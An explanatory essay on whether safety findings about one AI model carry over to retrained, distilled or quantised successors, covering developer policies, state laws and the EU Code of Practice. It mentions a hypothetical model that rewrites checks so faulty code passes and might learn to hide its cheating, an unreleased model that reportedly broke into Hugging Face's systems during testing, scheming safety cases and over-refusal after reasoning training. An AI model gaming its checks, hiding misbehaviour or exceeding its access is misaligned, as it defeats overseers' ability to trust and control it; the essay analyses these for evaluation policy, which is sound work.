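# What evidence should exempt a new AI model from earlier safety conclusions

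## How a safety finding passes from one model to the next

Companies that build large AI models test them for danger before releasing them. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people who supervise it. The result is a safety conclusion, or finding, which is a claim about how safe the model is, along with the evidence and conditions it rests on. A favourable finding is that the model is acceptably safe, while an adverse finding is that it is dangerous, behaves badly or needs special protection.

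Each finding concerns one model, and developers often replace a model within three months. They rarely repeat every test on the replacement. Usually they carry findings over, treating what they learned about an earlier model (the reference model) as true of the new one. Sometimes they argue instead that the new model differs too much for an old finding to apply. A developer that wants exemption from testing has to show that the new model is like one that did well, while a developer that wants exemption from a finding has to show that the new model is unlike one that did badly.

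Safety tests range from question sets that a computer runs and marks to long studies with people. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards against harm, such as filters, access limits and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, "High" for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for one that could open new ones. Developers publish the test results in a system card, their safety account of one model.

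### How new models descend from old ones

A model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of development. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model. Post-training refines the base model with examples to imitate or with rewards for good answers. Developers then combine the model, such as GPT-5, with filters, tools and an interface to make a product, such as ChatGPT. A new release can branch off at any of these stages, and the later it branches off, the more it shares with its predecessor. But there is only poor evidence that the predecessor's safety findings also apply to the later branches.

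A newly pretrained model keeps none of the old model's weights. The two models may share data sources, methods and a team, but a safety finding can be carried over from one to the other only by comparing their test results.

Further training can greatly change how a model behaves, even though the model keeps most of what it knows. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary chat models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. Under neutral instructions, the average toxicity score of the replies was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for versions trained by reward, and 41.9% for versions trained on written-out reasoning. That last group also refused 82.7% of harmless questions about right and wrong, up from 0.5%, so "less safe" doesn't fully describe the change. This kind of training usually aims only at accuracy.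 A developer that adds safety training afterwards may well get better results, but it would have to test the model to know.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Good safety results for both models beforehand don't guarantee that the student will be safe after training. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, and 3.1% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions) succeeded against it. For one student, Google's small Gemma-2-2B-IT, the success rate rose from 5.0% before the training to 21.6% after it, although the training was meant to make the model safer.

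A model can also pass on traits that nobody meant it to. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model sometimes picks up its teacher's fondness for cats after training only on number sequences the teacher generated. They named this effect subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often transfer too. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that takes little compute. But some of the original cases used OpenAI's own training service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

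Even quantisation, which seems the most harmless change, can make a model less safe. It stores the same weights with less precision so the model can run on a laptop or a phone. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten percentage points. The worst was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points while its refusals fell by 68.

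Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization shifted safety behaviour in both directions. One 4-bit model complied with jailbreaks 10.3 points less often than its original. Another was 6.2 points more likely to continue into harmful content when its reply had been started for it. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the effect depends on the particular pattern of rounding and can't be predicted from the number of bits. All of these models had around seven billion weights or fewer, and much larger ones may tolerate rounding better.

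Finally, a developer can sell the same weights as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. A finding about what the weights can do applies fully to both products, but what an unvetted user can get out of a product depends on its filters, so a finding about that does not fully carry over.

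### The parts of a safety conclusion

In the same card, for example, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 stays below a threshold it calls CB-2, the point at which a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In one of the tests, specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's help and then rated it. The biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, and no expert rated it as equal to a world leader in the field.

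The finding also depends on the exact version tested and the conditions of use. The specialists generally worked with a snapshot from partway through training, in a variant that had not been trained to refuse. The finished model would have refused many of their requests. The testers had web search and research tools, while the public gets the model behind filters.

Some findings carry over within a single system card, from an earlier snapshot to the model on sale. Applying them to the finished model assumes that the snapshot is representative of it and that the testers' elicitation was good enough, meaning that their prompts and tools brought out everything the model could do.

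A safety finding can rest on a false assumption even when its test results are correct. Google DeepMind's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument assumed that such harm requires both a top human's skill at stealth and some awareness by the model of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini did not have enough of both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges this assumption by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. If the objection is right, a successor model that inherits the finding also inherits the false assumption.

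Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the general form of the problem. A well-specified result has five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Two results form a chain only if the fields match where the results meet, or if separate evidence bridges the gap. Writing $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ for "the inference $C$ has enough support for its purpose", Reynolds's principle is

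$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

Two inferences can each be sound even when it is unsound to chain them together. In the case of Kadadekar's copies, the original model refused harmful requests, and the copy wrote as well as the original. It did not follow that the copy also refused harmful requests, because the comparison between the two models measured writing quality.

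Even the first field, the object, can be hard to identify. Reynolds warns that product names and version families do not establish continuity. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found the same model under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". A provider can also point an alias like "latest" at new weights without telling anyone, so *Silent Updates* (2026) does not accept such aliases as version identifiers. Uncertainty about versions has already obstructed regulators. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), in proceedings over xAI's chatbot Grok in late 2025, nobody could definitively distinguish the version that had produced harmful output from the version that was supposed to fix it.

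### Four moves and two errors

Suppose that a developer spends the spring testing a model, Heron 1. Outside biologists work with it for six weeks and conclude that it gives beginners no serious help towards a weapon. Engineers find that it cheats in 3 of every 100 long programming jobs by rewriting the checks on its work so that faulty code passes. The developer therefore has a person approve every command the model wants to run. In July the developer has a new model ready, Heron 2, which it made by giving Heron 1 two more months of reinforcement learning, partly on laboratory data and partly on programming jobs with stricter grading.

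The developer would like to skip the six weeks with the biologists. It argues that the pretraining is the same and that Heron 2 does no better on an automated biology quiz. Developers usually want to carry over a favourable finding like this because it saves time and money. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the company's earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions), on the grounds that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits.

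A regulator might ask the developer to keep the approvals for Heron 2 without waiting for a new count of the cheating. This would carry an adverse finding over to the new model. Regulators and outside critics are the most likely to support doing so, but a developer can prefer it too if the protection already exists and would be hard to prove unnecessary. For example, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could seriously help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. As a precaution, it had treated earlier, weaker models as if they could, so it did the same for Mythos 5.1 and applied matching protections.

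However, approvals slow customers down, and the Heron developer would rather drop them. It says that the stricter marking has trained the cheating away, so the adverse finding should no longer apply. Developers and paying users tend to disagree with regulators about such exemptions.

A biosecurity researcher objects that two months of training on laboratory data could have given Heron 2 the skill Heron 1 lacked, and asks for the favourable biology finding to be declared void until someone repeats the study. Outsiders usually raise this kind of objection, though a developer may raise it against its own findings. By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. The July argument for Opus 5 had drawn on the older rating.

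The Heron developer is now saying that its model is the same as its predecessor in biology but different in cheating. Both claims may be true, since what a model can do and what it tends to do need not change together. But if two months of training were enough to remove a habit, they might also have been enough to add a skill, and the developer should explain why they were not.

Any of these decisions can go wrong in two ways. The developer can exempt a model that is in fact dangerous, or it can retest one that is not. (With an adverse finding, the same errors are lifting safeguards that the model still needs and keeping ones that it does not.) Say that Heron 2 has become dangerous with probability $p$, that the harm would then cost $H$, and that the study costs $C$, delay included. If the study would reliably catch the danger, it is worth running whenever

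$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case counted losses above $1 billion as severe harm. If a study that would catch any such harm cost $2 million, an invented price, the developer should run it unless it is more than 99.8% sure that nothing has changed for the worse. Real studies miss things, so the chance of harm must be higher to justify running one. The developer and its customers pay for a needless study immediately, while much of the harm from a wrong exemption falls on the public, perhaps long afterwards.

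### Releases outpace the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026. The card for Opus 5 followed on 24 July, the one for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. The gaps between them were 45, 39 and 69 days. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, longer than any of these gaps, with six people working about a day a week to examine a published argument about a single model.

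Outside organisations rarely check a model's reported test results. Reuel and colleagues collected published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests). For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Developers therefore use the slow tests sparingly. OpenAI built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates, and still has experts do "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. Anthropic may leave out uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because it thinks the trials are unlikely to change its safety conclusion. It chose Claude Sonnet 5's cyber safeguards by comparing the model with related ones. Sonnet 5 was far weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, so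 Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those for Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert level for a dangerous capability, the models it develops before the next regular round of testing will too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that some of these abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase them between rounds of testing.

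## The rules that trigger fresh testing

Whether the Heron developer may skip the six weeks with the biologists depends first on its own written policy. The large developers have each published rules on when a model is new enough to need an assessment, and California and New York have added laws. Some of these rules are based on computing power or elapsed time, and others on a comparison with earlier models or a forecast of what the new one could do. Under all of them, the developer makes the initial decision about whether its model needs an assessment.

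### Anthropic: from a number to a judgement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". It also required testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

Effective compute adjusts the computation in a training run for progress in training methods. It is the amount of computation that developers would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some fixed earlier date. If $C$ is the number of operations in the run, and methods have become $A$ times more efficient since that date, then

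$$E = C \times A.$$

Suppose that Heron 1 took $10^{26}$ operations to train, and the developer later pretrains a successor with $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, using methods that need half as many operations for the same result. Computation has grown 2.5-fold, but effective compute has grown $2.5 \times 2 = 5$-fold, so the successor needs testing. By contrast, if Heron 2's two extra months of training added a fifth to the computation and the methods stayed the same, effective compute grew 1.2-fold, and only the three-month limit could have required a new test.

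The weak point is $A$, which nobody can observe directly. Developers infer it from general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts text. Two months of laboratory data could make Heron 2 much better at biology while barely changing such a measure.

Anthropic paired the factor of four with a safety buffer of six. It meant to set the warning level in its tests low enough that a model just below it would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model below the warning level at effective compute $E$ would then be safe up to about $6E$, and the next test would come by $4E$. This works only if the developer can predict how dangerous abilities grow with compute. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

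In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its three-month testing interval to six months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The most recent tests had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the extra days had improved them. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

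The same revision introduced the phrase "notably more capable". Anthropic would first make a quick preliminary assessment, and would make a comprehensive one only if the model was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. The phrase meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even if neither condition was met. In August 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, released that May, and ran some of the tests voluntarily.

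Which limit came first depended on the pace of progress. To illustrate a different rule, Anthropic imagines a period in which computation and efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If that period is a year, a fourfold rise takes

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 9} \approx 0.63 \text{ years},$$

or about seven and a half months, and the six-month limit comes first. If progress then doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, the fourfold limit would arrive in less than four months.

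In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. No such rule applied in the preliminary assessment when it was unclear whether a model was notably more capable. A developer that underestimated its model at that stage would never carry out the comprehensive assessment.

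Anthropic dropped these numbers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It was already finding the older approach hard to apply. Earlier that month, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

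Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse a model it releases if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. For a model used only internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis if it concludes that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those already analysed. It then has 30 days from reaching that conclusion to publish, however long the model has been in use.

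Anthropic does not define "significantly". It also changed which models count for the comparison, which may matter more. In the 2024 version, new models were compared with the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, so small steps added up. If four releases in a row each raised effective compute 1.5-fold, the total increase would be about 3.4-fold after three and 5.1-fold after four, so the fourth would have triggered a full assessment. Under version 3.4, a model counts for the comparison if its system card includes a risk analysis. If each of the four releases gets a short one, none needs a separate analysis as long as it is not significantly better than the release before it.

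The regular risk reports limit this drift because they cover every public model. But at Anthropic's release pace between June and November 2026, three or four models would come out between reports six months apart. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models as a group in those reports and to justify the grouping.

Anthropic makes all these decisions itself, and the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation. The policy has no rule for borderline cases, and it does not require the company to explain publicly why a model did not meet the trigger. Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, can request a review at other times. About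 once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Outsiders learn the most from the system cards that come with each release.

### Google DeepMind: material changes

Google DeepMind also dropped the numerical triggers from its Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version, from May 2024, it aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the third version, from September 2025, DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and it decides for itself what is meaningful or material. Between assessments it relies on its alert levels.

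When a model reaches an alert level, DeepMind may add protections before it knows whether the danger is real. It did this in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached the alert level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders learn the outcome from model cards, Google's equivalent of system cards, but the timing depends on what Google counts as a release. In March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a card, saying the release was experimental, and published one about three weeks later.

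### OpenAI: a plausible chance of danger

Under Section 3.2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. (A Safeguards Report is an internal document on the protections for a deployment and how well they work.) This rule doesn't measure how much a model differs from an earlier one. OpenAI can leave a deployment out either because it sees no real chance that the model reaches a threshold, or because it expects the model to reach one but considers the existing protections sufficient.

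OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks through tools) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant ones that only OpenAI's staff use;
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
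- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

OpenAI's example of changed deployment is stricter than anything in Anthropic's trigger, since it can require a fresh assessment of unchanged weights. That makes sense, because a customer who can fine-tune a model may be able to train away its refusals. The example of incremental updates is partly circular, because OpenAI has to assess an update if its capability has jumped unexpectedly, but such a jump is hard to notice without testing.

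Footnote 6 of the framework, attached to that last example, covers models derived from earlier ones. When OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises a model that it found to be below the High threshold, the result will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" could mean tests, safeguards or both. The footnote probably covers tests as well, because it is attached to a sentence about which deployments need assessing.

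This default is reasonable as a rule about capability. A quantised copy rarely knows more than its original, and a student model is usually weaker than its teacher. The default is more doubtful for fine-tuning, which could mean anything from a change of tone to Heron 2's two months of laboratory data. The footnote also doesn't cover behaviour. Some of Kadadekar's quantised copies lost many of their refusals without writing any worse, and that result is no reason to believe their capability rose. OpenAI might answer that refusals hardly matter in a model too weak to cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a fair answer for severe harm, but it doesn't justify applying a finding about the original's behaviour to the copy.

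The footnote applies in far fewer cases than it did in 2025, because it covers only descendants of models rated below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three sizes of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The footnote could therefore apply to their descendants only for AI self-improvement, the remaining category that OpenAI tracks. By November, the largest model, Astra, was rated High in self-improvement too, though Sol was not, according to the GPT-6.2 card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The footnote therefore cannot apply to Astra's descendants in any of the three categories.

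A covered model goes through OpenAI's automated tests first and does not always get the slow ones. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that would indicate that the model has reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that it is not High and end the testing there. The group can also ask for a deep dive, such as a laboratory study. Heron 2's score on the biology quiz did not change, so it could plausibly pass at OpenAI without a biologist examining it.

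The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it, while the company's board can reverse decisions. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", a term it does not define, and it may redact or summarise them. It does not have to disclose that it considered a model and decided the framework did not cover it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and objects that it hardly describes the tests.

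When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has often assumed that the model has. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, records that the company has done this even without direct evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development, and paused some of the work. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time the company had placed a model at that level.

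This caution depends on someone suspecting that a model is dangerous. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Although this was a failure of monitoring rather than of the scope of testing, a "plausible chance" test relies on the same kind of forecast about a model's abilities and can fail in the same way.

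OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which takes about 20% extra computation. OpenAI still has to judge which models are as capable as Sol, but it no longer has to forecast what they might do.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said on 18 August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described there. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It nevertheless used the 2025 definition to rate Astra in September, and the GPT-6.2 card still used the High and Critical levels in November.

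### The release of GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, one day before the date on the current framework, and published no system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

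Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improvements made a report more important, since more sophisticated models can pose greater risks.

Whether a new model needs fresh testing can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 but far better at programming than GPT-4o, the model many customers would replace with it. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's framework does not define "frontier model", so the company could compare GPT-4.1 with o3 without breaking its own rules.

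Within ten days, outside testers reported problems that no comparison of capability would have revealed. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after both were fine-tuned on insecure code. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and permitted deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. These results do not show that GPT-4.1 could cause severe harm, so OpenAI may have been right that the framework required nothing more. But customers who switched from GPT-4o had reason to want this information and would have looked for it in a system card.

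OpenAI put some test results for GPT-4.1 on a public web page that May, and it has since published more than its framework clearly requires. In October 2026, for example, it issued *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety card for an incremental update, with sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and how well the models obey restrictions.

### California and New York

State law now limits this freedom somewhat. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

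This law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It counts raw operations, with no adjustment for better methods. Heron 1, at exactly $10^{26}$, would fall just outside the law, while Heron 2, the same model with two months of extra training, would be covered at $1.2 \times 10^{26}$. A distilled model could also fall outside the law if its own training used little computation, however much it had learned from its teacher. Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.1 would have needed a report, because OpenAI has not published how much computation went into it.

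The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Each developer therefore writes and applies its own test, but outsiders can read the test and compare it with what the developer does. The law has no special rule for doubtful cases. However, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies some reason to publish a new report when they are unsure. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions.

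New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This was nearly the reverse of OpenAI's footnote 6, because it applied the full rules to such models by default. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same duty to report on new and substantially modified frontier models. New York also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and that office will be able to question how they classify their models.

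Neither state prescribes particular tests. If the Heron developer's own framework allowed it to rely on the spring study, it could publish a report for Heron 2 that summarised the old finding and explained why it still applied, without bringing the biologists back. Both states leave open how good that explanation has to be, while the European Union's code of practice is much more specific.

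## The European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can show that it meets the duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote its safety chapter. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only.

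Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Normally it must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. It reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in a Model Report. The Code considers at least 20 business days (four weeks) appropriate for most kinds of evaluation, which is a large part of the time between some releases.

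Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, a developer can skip some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model can have this status for manipulation but not for biological weapons.

### Which earlier models count as safe

The earlier model has to be a "safe reference model". It can qualify if the developer has completed the Code's full assessment and concluded that the model's risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The AI Office does not have to approve the developer's conclusion.

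A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can qualify without any such assessment. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that April without a system card, could meet this condition on its date alone. The clause was probably meant as a transition, because no model had completed the Code's process when the Code appeared and developers would have had nothing to compare with, but it has no end date. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing models only a year later. During that year, a developer can justify a new model by comparing it with an old one whose compliance the AI Office cannot yet enforce.

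The clause is more useful to developers of smaller, cheaper models than to developers of the most capable ones. A leading model of late 2026 would score far above any model from before July 2025, so it would fail the comparison.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about another company's model if it has all the information needed to assess that model in full, including the weights. A developer with less information, such as one that has only downloaded an open model's weights, would have to argue that it still knows enough.

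Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For a model from before July 2025, this is the only condition that concerns danger directly. It offers little protection if nobody tested the model much, since grounds for concern may have gone unnoticed.

The Code leaves open whether a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" can become a reference for the next one. Appendix 2 describes parts of such a model's assessment as "exempted and/or reduced", so the model arguably never completed the full process. On that reading, developers must always compare with a fully assessed model, and small improvements add up until a release fails the test. A developer could reply that the model completed every step that applied to it. Several small improvements could then pass one after another, as they can under version 3.4 of Anthropic's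 policy.

### What the new model has to show

The developer first identifies how the new model could contribute to the risk in question. The new model can pass the test only if the developer foresees no scenario materially different from those for the reference model. For example, it would fail if it could operate laboratory equipment and the reference model could only explain a laboratory procedure.

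The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. A large drop on one benchmark cannot make up for a rise on another. But the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

The models must also have no known differences that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk. This covers differences in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards and "affordances", such as the tools a model can use. Any other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased would also disqualify the new model.

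Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty when a developer judges the scores, the known differences and its own knowledge of the reference model. They do not require one for the judgement about scenarios. One way to apply the margin to a benchmark is

$$s_{\text{new}} + m \le s_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the two scores, $\varepsilon$ is the difference that the developer treats as negligible, and $m$ is the safety margin. Suppose that the reference model scores 60%, the developer treats one percentage point as negligible, and it adds a margin of two points. The new model may then score at most 59%. Without the margin it could score 61%. The Code gives no figure for either number, so the developer decides whether "no higher" means slightly higher or clearly lower.

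One objection is that light-weight benchmarks miss too much. A model can become far more useful in a laboratory while its score on a biology quiz stays the same. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers skip elaborate tests if a simple but rigorous one has conclusively ruled out a given level of risk, so that they can save effort for the tests that matter most. This is sensible when a model fails an easy test of a dangerous skill, but the argument is weaker when two models get the same score, because the test may be too crude to tell them apart.

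The final Code does limit this problem. The benchmarks must be relevant to the risk and at least state of the art, which should exclude a quiz that every recent model passes. Developers must also run them under the Code's rules for full evaluations, which require good elicitation and precautions against models that deliberately underperform. (The Code separately provides for quick checks during development that need not meet this standard, and those would not be enough here.)

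The condition on differences also has a gap: it covers only *known* differences, and a developer that studies its new model less will know of fewer. The Code partly closes this gap by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but it does not specify how much testing is needed.

### Heron 2 takes the test

Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run is legally the same model. Heron 2 comes from the same run as Heron 1, so it counts as a new version of that model. The developer can still compare the two, because "model" in Appendix 2 means a single version. Calling Heron 2 an update would not avoid an assessment, because a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine the case for its safety must complete a full assessment before releasing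 the change.

Suppose Heron 1 went through the Code's process in the spring and the AI Office has its report. For harmful manipulation, Heron 2 probably passes. The developer foresees no new scenario, the extra training had nothing to do with persuasion, and the score stayed at 61% on one persuasion benchmark and fell from 48% to 46% on another. But these tests are among the least developed. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk.

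For biological weapons, Heron 2 fails the test even though its score on the biology quiz has not changed. The developer trained the model on laboratory data and can foresee that such training might help someone make a weapon. It could try to show that the training had no such effect, but that would require something like the six-week study it hoped to skip.

Heron 2 also fails the test for cyberattack risk, because two months of programming jobs raised its score on a hacking benchmark from 38% to 46%, which is hard to call a minor increase.

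The risk of loss of control depends partly on whether a person approves every command. The developer accepted Heron 1's habit of cheating only on that condition. If it drops the approvals for Heron 2, the comparison fails because Heron 2 lacks a safeguard that made the reference model acceptable. If it keeps them, it still has to consider whether stricter grading taught Heron 2 to cheat less or to hide its cheating better. The adverse finding about Heron 1 therefore affects Heron 2 even though the developer is only asking to be excused from tests.

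Outside evaluators must therefore test Heron 2 for risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, and also from loss of control if the approvals are removed. The Code does not require them to repeat the six-week study, but they need enough time and access to test the model properly.

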